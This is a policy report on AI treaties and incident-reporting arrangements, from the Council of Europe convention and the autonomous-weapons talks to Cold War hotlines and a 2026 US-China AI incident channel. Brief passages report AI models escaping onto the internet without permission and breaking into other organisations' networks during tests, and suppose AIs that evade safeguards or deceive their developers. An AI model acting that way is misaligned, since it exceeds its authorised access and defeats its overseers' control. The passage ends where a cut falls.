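The 1963 test ban dealt with fallout that was already coming down and left the arms race for later. Several AI agreements similarly address present harms, so a government can accept them even if it dismisses the risk of human extinction. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has produced a treaty on AI. Governments in Geneva have agreed to draft rules on autonomous weapons, and the European Union (EU) has banned apps that make fake nude images.

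### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its preamble lists concerns such as discrimination, surveillance and censorship, and its articles do not mention extinction or loss of control. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

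The treaty text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), places its duties on governments, which then have to write the rules for everyone else:

- Article 16 requires them to have measures for identifying and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These include testing systems before their first use, "where appropriate". Each government must also consider whether to suspend or ban uses that it finds incompatible with those values.
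- Under Articles 14 and 15, people whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain and to get enough information to contest its decisions.
- Article 25 requires governments to exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights and democracy, again "as appropriate".
- Article 26 requires each government to have an independent body with enough power, expertise and money to oversee compliance.

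Governments must report on their progress within two years of joining. They settle disputes by negotiation and face no penalty for breaking the rules.

The exemptions cover much of what worries people about catastrophe. The convention does not apply to national defence. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* described these as the usual exemptions "necessary to satisfy multiple nations".

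Private companies were the hardest subject in the negotiations. The United States wanted to leave them out of the convention, while the European Commission wanted to include them. Under the compromise in Article 3, the full convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway and the EU have chosen to apply the duties, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

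Ten parties signed the convention on the first day, including the United States, Britain and the EU, and Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). But signatories are not bound by the convention until they ratify it, and by 23 October 2026 only the EU had done so, on 15 May. The convention enters into force at least three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. Even if four more parties had ratified it on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. By comparison, the partial test ban entered into force about two months after it was signed.

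The one ratification is also weak evidence that the convention changed behaviour, because the EU promised other countries to do what its own law already required. It declared that it would carry out its duties regarding companies through its AI Act, which it had adopted in June 2024, before the convention opened for signature.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person intervening. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decided in 2013 to take up the subject. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

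The main dispute about autonomous weapons is whether the existing laws of war are enough. These laws already forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. Russia argues that they fully cover autonomous weapons, and that such weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Most governments think the laws were not designed for machines that choose targets.

In 2023 the parties got around this dispute by asking the experts to agree on the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025), so nobody had to decide first whether the result would be binding. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report at a meeting recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.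 The experts had agreed on a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life. People must also be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

The November conference then had to decide what to do with these elements. Løvold (2026) describes two of the proposals in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, and The Science Diplomat (November 2026) reports the American one.

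| Proposal | Timetable | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico | 25 days of negotiation, ending in 2027 | A draft binding protocol |
| Peru's ambassador, as committee chair | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol |
| United States | Five years | A non-binding agreement |
| Decision of 21 November 2026 | 2027 and 2028 | An "international instrument", with its legal force still undecided |

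The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments as supporting binding rules or open to them (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW works by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to prevent a mandate for a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that governments had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

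Both descriptions are fair. The experts will now draft an instrument, which they were never allowed to do before, but no army has to change anything yet. By the end of 2028, governments will have spent 15 years on this question, even though it doesn't require them to agree about superintelligence.

### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

"Nudification" apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. An EU ban on them began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The EU added it to the AI Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, so companies had about four months to comply. A company that breaks one of the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover,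 whichever is higher.

Hardly anyone disputed the harm. The victims are identifiable, the images are easy to recognise, and few governments would want to defend the product. In the earlier inequality, b was large and c was close to zero. The EU also has a parliament, courts and regulators that can impose a rule on 27 countries, whereas the negotiators in Geneva have no such institutions.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the same amendment postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring or policing, to December 2027 and August 2028. Many of these duties concern testing and human oversight. In May, the EU had promised to apply the Council of Europe convention to companies through the AI Act. Ten weeks later, it delayed some of the most relevant parts of the Act.

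### Agreeing for different reasons

Cass Sunstein, the critic of precaution, calls agreements like the nudification ban "incompletely theorized." In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Harvard Law Review, 1995), he observed that people often accept the same rule without agreeing on why it is right. For example, some people may want to protect an endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, others because they want stable ecosystems, and others because the species might yield a medicine. If they had to agree on one reason first, they might never protect it. Sunstein thought that judges in particular should often decide cases this way, since it lets them resolve a dispute without declaring anyone's deepest beliefs wrong.

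Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They were concerned that AI policy researchers had split into two groups, one working on near-term problems and the other on long-term ones. They proposed that the groups cooperate on selected policies that both find useful, while keeping their separate views of what matters most. The joint statement that six authors with opposed views of AI's future published in 2025 is close to what they proposed. However, Stix and Maas were writing about scholars, whereas governments may also worry that a compromise will give a rival a military advantage.

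Sunstein also described the reverse, where people agree on an abstract principle but not on what it requires. The experts' report on autonomous weapons is an example. Austria wanted the report to become the basis for treaty negotiations, although it complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. Turkey stated, in another UN transcript, that the words "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and that the text should not be a step towards a binding agreement.

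Parties to an AI treaty can carry out a concrete rule without discussing their different reasons for agreeing to it, but if they agree only on an abstraction, they still have to settle the original dispute before anyone's behaviour changes. The Council of Europe convention partly has this second problem. It requires governments to match their measures to the "severity and probability" of harm, so a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and one that puts it at 10% could both comply while doing very different things.

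### Do the two concerns compete?

Some people object to any talk of extinction because they think it distracts from harms AI is already causing. *Nature* made this argument in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. If the argument is right, a treaty negotiator might have to choose between appealing to people worried about extinction and appealing to people worried about present harms.

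Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. All then rated their concern about various risks.

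In the experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern by a wide margin. The large sample makes it unlikely that the experiments missed a big effect. But reading a few headlines is very different from years of news coverage, and people give nothing up by answering a survey. Parliaments also find it harder than individuals do to attend to two issues at once.

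Institutions face some trade-offs between work on current harms and work on catastrophic risks. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, left bias and privacy out of their 2026 report, though the UN panel's wider brief covers some of what they dropped. The EU addresses both concerns in the AI Act, which now bans nudification apps and also places duties on developers of models that pose "systemic" risks. The EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, rather than because of this trade-off.

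There is less evidence on whether dealing with present harms reduces support for action on catastrophic ones. Hoes and Gilardi's main result does not settle this, because their participants read about problems, not about governments solving them. The partial test ban may have quietened protest by removing fallout, so the possibility should be taken seriously. The danger seems smaller for AI, because fallout and the arms race had the same visible source, whereas few people who worry about losing control of AI would feel reassured by a ban on fake nude images.

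### Which duties would also reduce catastrophic risk

A rule written for one harm can help against another if it gives governments information, staff or legal powers that they can use for both.

| Duty | Source | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before first use | Council of Europe convention | Useful if governments include tests for dangerous abilities, which they do not have to do |
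| Exchange of information on risks | Council of Europe convention | Useful as an early warning, but with no deadline or required content |
| Independent national oversight | Council of Europe convention | Builds expertise and powers, though not over defence |
| Human judgement and control over weapons | Geneva elements | Limits what an AI system could do if it malfunctioned; not binding |
| Reporting of serious incidents by developers of the most advanced models | EU AI Act | Direct, but only under EU law |
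| Complaints and explanations for people affected | Council of Europe convention | Very little |
| Ban on nudification apps | EU AI Act | Almost none |

The convention's exemption for research does not apply to information exchange, and Article 25 specifically mentions risks that have "arisen in research contexts". A government that learned of an alarming result in a company's laboratory would therefore have a duty, though a loosely worded one, to share it with the other parties. But the convention does not oblige companies to report incidents, so the government might never learn of the result.

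The weapons talks bear on one of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control, the access and authority that people give an AI system. A system that cannot fire without human approval has less authority, whatever goals it has learned. The United States and China have separately affirmed the principle of human approval for nuclear weapons. In August, a draft of the Geneva text also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to an ICRC (2026) working paper. Engineers who learned how to meet those requirements for weapons could apply much of that knowledge to other AI systems.

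None of these efforts covers the stage that most concerns people who expect a catastrophe, when a company is training a powerful model or using it internally before release. The convention mostly exempts such models, and the Geneva talks cover only weapons. The internal OpenAI model that reached the internet without permission in September is a borderline case. A lawyer could argue that the convention applies because testing the model could have interfered with people's rights. A government that disagreed could apply the research exemption.

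### Adding duties later

The preamble to the Council of Europe convention allows for "further instruments" to supplement it. The parties must also meet periodically to consider additions. Amending the convention is difficult because the Council's Committee of Ministers has to approve the change and every party then has to accept it. The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure doesn't require unanimity. A separate protocol on, say, advanced AI models would be easier than an amendment, because the governments that wanted it could join without waiting for the rest.

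Adding new countries is also slow. China took no part in the negotiations, so it could join only after the convention enters into force and every existing party agrees to invite it.

The CCW is itself a framework convention, and in 1995 its parties added a protocol banning blinding laser weapons, which no army had yet used widely. A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the countries that accepted it, but under the consensus rule a single objector can block its adoption. Governments that lose patience can negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined.

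The EU has the most practical procedure. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the list of banned practices every year, and Parliament and a qualified majority of governments can then change the law even if some countries object. The nudification ban shows they will use this power when a harm is obvious. They could also ban a dangerous use of advanced AI, and companies from anywhere would have to comply to sell in the EU. But the ban would not apply to a system that an American or Chinese company developed and kept for its own use in its home country.

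## Cold War measures to prevent accidental conflict

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install a telegraph link between their capitals about six weeks before they signed the partial test ban. The link was an early confidence-building measure, meant to keep the two countries from starting a war by mistake. It removed no weapons and settled no argument about the arms race. Over the next 23 years, each country still regarded the other as its most dangerous enemy, but they agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents and missile launches and to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other. They also agreed, together with 33 other countries, to announce large troop exercises.

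### Separating accidents from disarmament

Governments that fear a surprise attack watch for signs of one, but many of the signs are ambiguous. A missile test can look like the start of a strike, and an army may move tanks to the border for either an exercise or an invasion. If one side puts its forces on alert, the other may think it is preparing to attack. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) explains that rules and exchanges of information make states more predictable when they know little about each other's capabilities and intentions. A government can accept such measures without disarming or deciding that its rival is harmless.

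The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and experts met in Geneva to discuss them in 1958, without conclusive results. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both suggested better communications between heads of government, according to the official history published with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on the hotline. But the Soviet Union had made its suggestion part of a plan for general disarmament and would not separate the two.

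The Cuban missile crisis that October showed how slow diplomatic messages were. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by Western Union messenger, and the ambassador later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). In December the United States proposed that governments could adopt measures against accidental war one at a time. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline six months later.

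### What the agreements required

| Agreement | Main duties | Numbers | Who ran it | How a party could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Keep a link working and deliver messages promptly to the head of government | One wire circuit and one radio circuit | Agencies that each government chose | By using the link |
| Accidents Measures, 1971 | Report dangerous nuclear incidents; announce some missile launches | None | The two governments, mainly through the hotline | With its own radar and satellites; no inspections |
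| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Avoid collisions and mock attacks; announce dangerous activities | Usually three to five days' notice; no minimum distances | The two navies | Crews could watch each other |
| Helsinki, 1975 | Announce large exercises | Over 25,000 troops; 21 days' notice | 35 governments, through diplomats | By attending, if invited |
| Stockholm, 1986 | Announce exercises, invite observers and admit inspectors | Usually 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 42 days' notice | The same 35 governments | Inspections that the host could not refuse |

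The original hotline connected teleprinters, not telephones, by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English. Each government supplied the coding tapes for the messages it sent, so neither had to reveal the codes it used elsewhere.

The Accidents Measures Agreement came out of talks on limiting nuclear missiles, where the delegations had set up a separate working group on accidents. *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) requires each side to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each must also tell the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. Article 4 requires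 each side to give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory toward the other.

The 1971 agreement left each government to maintain its own safeguards "as it deems necessary" and to judge which incidents were serious enough to report. An accident inside a weapons store may not be as easy for a rival to see as a missile launch. But a government that expected its rival to notice an unexplained nuclear explosion had a strong reason to explain it first.

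In 1988, the two governments extended the launch notices to all their long-range ballistic missiles, with at least 24 hours' warning. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) still considers launch notices one of the most important tools for reducing the risk of war. It warns that a mistake is becoming more likely because more countries and private organisations are launching rockets.

The Helsinki Final Act of August 1975 was politically rather than legally binding, and it did not require governments to invite observers to their exercises. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced a very large exercise, Zapad-81, without stating how many troops would take part. The United States complained that this broke the Helsinki rules, but it had no right to send inspectors to count the troops.

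An example with invented numbers shows why inspections matter. Suppose that one large troop movement in a hundred is the start of an attack, and that armies announce 95% of their real exercises. If attackers never announce anything, the chance that an unannounced movement is an attack is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

and an announced movement is safe. But if attackers send false notices as often as peaceful armies send true ones, the chance is 1% with or without a notice, and the notice is worthless. Europeans had reason to worry about this, because the Soviet Union and its allies had held exercises in Czechoslovakia shortly before invading it in 1968.

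At Stockholm in 1986, governments agreed to normally invite observers to exercises of 17,000 troops or more. They also had to publish a calendar of exercises for the coming year and announce the largest ones two years ahead. A country that suspected a breach could demand an inspection and have its officers on the ground within 36 hours. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, the same number the Soviet Union had offered in the test ban talks more than 20 years earlier. In August 1987, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

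### How the navies handled incidents

Soviet and American crews were already endangering each other at sea by bumping ships, aiming weapons and flying low over decks to gather intelligence or disrupt exercises. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while making close passes over the aircraft carrier Essex, killing everyone on the plane. The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970.

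Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions and kept it away from political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The Soviet side wanted minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the American side preferred general rules of good seamanship. The Soviet negotiators gave way on the understanding that they could raise the question again. The two countries still disagreed about minimum distances in 2017, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*.

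Under the agreement, ships watching the other navy must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, also lists rules against simulating attacks, shining lights at a ship's bridge, performing aerobatics over ships and hindering carriers as they launch or recover aircraft. In 1973 the two sides extended the ban on simulated attacks to each other's civilian ships. The agreement did not regulate encounters between submerged submarines, which both navies preferred to keep secret.

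The navies dealt with problems in several stages:

1. Ships signalled what they were about to do, using international signals and a special code that the two navies developed in the agreement's first year.
2. If a crew thought the other side had broken a rule, it recorded what happened.
3. The offended navy complained through a naval attaché, an officer posted to the embassy in the other country's capital, without involving politicians or the press.
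4. Admirals discussed the year's incidents at an annual meeting, alternately in Washington and Moscow.

Before the first annual meeting in 1973, the head of the American delegation, Vice Admiral Weinel, told his officers to be completely honest and to admit that the Russians might be right. When his Soviet counterpart arrived without his luggage, Weinel joked that the Americans had not finished searching it. The airline had lost it, but the Soviet admiral took the joke seriously and praised Weinel's honesty for the rest of the visit (Winkler, 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*).

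Secrecy made it easier to admit fault. The American navy had a stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for the documents it took to these meetings. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that at one meeting in the 1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. Today, a navy often learns of a complaint when the other side publishes a video.

### Evidence that the measures helped

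During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the hotline made American and Soviet intentions clearer, including hostile ones. The United States used it to prevent the Soviet Union from misunderstanding American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. On 8 June, while American aircraft were flying towards the USS Liberty, an intelligence ship that Israeli forces had attacked, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where they were going and why. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria.

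Nobody can show that war would have followed without these messages. Ruhl notes that most crisis messages are classified, and that researchers cannot rerun a crisis without a hotline. Crises in which leaders used a hotline are also easier to remember than crises that ended peacefully without one.

The evidence on the naval agreement is better, but the incident counts do not all measure the same thing. Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. According to Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, Winkler's history of these encounters lists some 250 between 1945 and 1972 and over 300 since. That is about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it, so Winkler's list must leave out many of the incidents in Pedrozo's figures. The later part also includes encounters with the Chinese navy, so a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading.

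Incidents had also fallen before, without an agreement. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) describes a marked drop from late 1968 through 1969, partly because the United States had expressed concern. Incidents rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 ships. Political relations were improving when the two navies signed the agreement in 1972, and the improvement might have reduced harassment even without it.

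The 1973 Arab-Israeli war was an early test of the agreement. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, but Pedrozo found no serious incidents between them. The early 1980s were harder, because relations had worsened badly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times around the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the American navy considered postponing the annual meeting. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and that a delay might let Moscow claim the United States had broken the agreement.

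The delegation went to Moscow two weeks later but declined the more extravagant entertainment. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Winkler (2022) recalls that the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Over the next three years, the Soviet navy stopped some kinds of harassment after American complaints, and the American navy changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers.

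In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese search for wreckage. The United States protested through the naval agreement. Admiral Foley, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, later summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and the harassment stopped after the protest. In 1985 the American defence secretary delayed the agreement's annual meeting by six months after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, but the meeting still took place.

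In these episodes, one navy complained about a specific practice and the other stopped it. Friendlier relations cannot explain that, so the episodes are better evidence that the agreement worked than the fall in 1972–74 is. The agreement probably contributed to the earlier fall too, but the published figures do not show how much.

The naval agreement did not prevent the collisions of February 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The American ships were sailing through Soviet territorial waters to assert a right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another country's waters peacefully. The agreement covers the high seas, and both crews were acting deliberately. The two governments settled the dispute in 1989 by agreeing on how to interpret the law of innocent passage. A separate agreement that year restricted other dangerous military activities, such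 as interfering with the other side's command networks (United Nations, 1990).

Several of these agreements led to further ones. Governments modernised the hotline three times. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* records that at least a dozen NATO members eventually had naval agreements with Moscow. In 1990, four years after Stockholm, NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed to limit tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe. But Mikhail Gorbachev's changes to Soviet policy also help to explain both agreements.

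The navies made no such progress towards reducing their fleets. From 1986 the Soviet Union proposed wider limits, such as keeping naval forces out of certain areas, but the United States refused because it depended more on the sea than the Soviet Union did. Lacy (1991) concluded in *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building* that such measures were mostly either "manageable but marginal" or unacceptable.

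### What the rivals had to agree on

Rivals can adopt such measures while disagreeing about each other. Soviet and American leaders disagreed about who was the aggressor, and neither had to concede the point to sign. But they did share a view of the danger, since both believed that an incident could start a war that neither wanted. Redden and Saunders consider this fear of escalation probably the most important reason for the 1972 agreement. A Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that his navy's leaders worried about the inexperience of their young captains.

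The two sides had other reasons to sign. By 1970 Soviet ships were spying on the American navy much as American ships spied on theirs, so each could harm the other's crews. The Soviet navy also gained prestige from dealing with the American navy as an equal.

Agreements to prevent accidents are less effective when one side fears accidents less, as relations between the United States and China show. The two countries agreed on naval consultations in 1998 and adopted detailed rules in 2014 that borrowed from the Soviet agreement, yet dangerous encounters continued. Redden and Saunders argue that the rules were already sufficient, but that Chinese leaders thought they could manage the risk of escalation and used the danger of a collision to discourage American surveillance near China's coast. One Chinese officer told the Americans that China valued its people's safety but put national security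 first.

The rivals therefore need to agree only that accidents are likely enough and bad enough to be worth preventing. For AI, this would be easier than agreeing on the probability of extinction. But a government that considers accidents unlikely, or thinks it can gain by making its rival afraid of them, may not follow the rules it has agreed to.

### Whether safety rules encourage risk-taking

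Rules that make a dangerous activity safer may encourage people to do more of it. If the rules cut the chance of an incident in each encounter by 60%, but navies then meet two and a half times as often, the number of incidents stays the same. The historian Yuan Zhang argues that both governments wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited their other military aims. Zhang's *Beyond Competition* argues that the 1972 agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation" without easing the tension between the two countries. China's objection to American surveillance raises a similar problem, because safety rules protect an activity that China wants to end.

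The best reply is that the danger had not stopped either side before. Redden and Saunders cite one account in which more than 200 American airmen died in air incidents with Soviet forces in the early Cold War, but the surveillance flights continued. If governments will send crews into danger anyway, it makes sense to protect them. The reply is weaker when a safety measure leads a government to do something it would otherwise have avoided. For example, a hotline for AI accidents would do harm if it made generals confident enough to deploy an autonomous weapon they had not tested properly.

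### From warships to AI systems

*AI and International Stability*, published in January 2021 by the American think tank CNAS, proposed confidence-building measures for military AI, based on countries' shared interest in avoiding inadvertent war. CNAS worried that autonomous systems would follow their programming in situations their commanders had not foreseen, and that fighting might become too fast for people to control. Today's AI models understand instructions much better than those of 2021, but they do not follow them reliably enough to remove the first worry.

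In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, this would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The article proposes extending the American-Chinese naval rules to uncrewed ships and aircraft, banning nuclear weapons on them, and agreeing on a signal to show that a machine is no longer under control. The signal would help because complaining to the other navy works only if its commanders can stop what their forces are doing.

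Shoker and colleagues' 2023 workshop, organised by OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, looked beyond weapons to general-purpose AI models. Its proposals included hotlines, shared incident reports, joint exercises and published descriptions of what a model can do. The next year, Ruhl proposed an American-Chinese agreement modelled on the 1971 agreement. Each government would use a hotline to report AI accidents, and might also announce major training runs and new military AI systems as it would a missile launch. In 2026 the two governments took up the idea of a channel for AI incidents.

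These proposals are harder to carry out because private companies develop most advanced AI models. In 1972, the navies that negotiated the rules also ran the ships that had to follow them. Pedrozo describes a similar problem at sea, where some of the Chinese harassment came from fishing boats and cargo ships that a navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered. A government also cannot announce a training run it does not know about. When Ruhl wrote, an American executive order required companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies would have to take part in an AI agreement, either voluntarily or because their governments required it.

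The other difficulty is that a rival can see little of an AI system inside a data centre. Soviet sailors could watch an American destroyer, and radar could detect a missile whether or not anyone had announced it. If a company fails to report a training run or an AI that evades its safeguards, the other government may never find out. Inspectors could help, but War on the Rocks notes that China tends to want trust before verification, while Western governments hope that verification will create trust.

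Some AI incidents would still give a government a strong reason to disclose them. If an American AI agent began attacking Chinese computer networks without anyone's orders, China would probably notice and might think the attack was deliberate. The US government would then want to explain quickly, as it would after an accidental missile launch. It would have no such reason to tell China about an AI that deceived its developers in a laboratory, although that might be a more important warning of loss of control. The company developing the AI might also want to keep the incident from competitors, customers and investors. A duty to report such cases would work only if governments had a way to learn what happens inside the companies.

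## The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their presidents described the danger very differently that month. On 14 September Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Ten days later in Washington, Xi Jinping said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The channel resembles the Cold War hotline, but the US and Soviet governments had a much clearer idea of the accident they were trying to prevent.

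### What Trump and Xi have said about the danger

Trump mostly talks about AI as a race. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland in September. His tone softened a little after the summit. In early November, Reuters reported, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

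Xi's phrase "human control" could mean that an AI system obeys its operators, that an officer approves each strike, or that the state decides what chatbots may tell people. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China's leaders see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Xi is not proposing to slow down, however, and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

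Both governments are concerned that military AI could make rivals more likely to misjudge each other. China warned of this in a 2021 position paper, and American officials now give much the same reason for wanting a channel. A president who sees no chance of AI causing extinction can still share this concern, and the channel does not limit anyone's AI development.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Joe Biden left office. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government had announced plans to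 automate that decision, so the agreement required no visible change.

The Trump administration made its own proposal on 20 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and suggested that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen that subject. China's account of the meeting listed AI among the topics but did not address the proposal.

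Five days later the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to the channel and to a regular dialogue on AI. The timing was favourable because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had unexpectedly broken into other organisations' networks during internal tests, and both companies had announced slowdowns. The networks OpenAI's models broke into included that of the AI company Hugging Face.

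In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent added two subjects to the dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He also warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

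Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Eight days later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Two accounts of the same agreement

The two governments published separate accounts of the September summit. The American account is a White House fact sheet, which the Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' eight-point list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The last two rows of the table compare what each side published about Shenzhen.

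| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), a term that both leaders agreed to use | "AI" throughout, with no mention of a new term |
| Dialogue | The countries "established" it | The countries "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
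| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, November | Humans always involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | Xi said that AI should always remain under human control |
| Military decisions, November | No major operation without a human, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |

Apart from the name, the September texts are so close that officials probably negotiated the wording together. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. If the White House term ever entered a binding text, a government could argue that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent was not an "SI incident" and so did not have to be reported. The Chinese wording leaves less room for that argument. Neither text is binding, so for now each government can use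 its own term.

The difference over Shenzhen is more serious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents human control as something Xi said the countries should ensure, and does not describe an agreement about military decisions. Xi may have agreed to one in the room. But the public evidence for it is Bessent's interview, and Bessent described it in three ways, all of which appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

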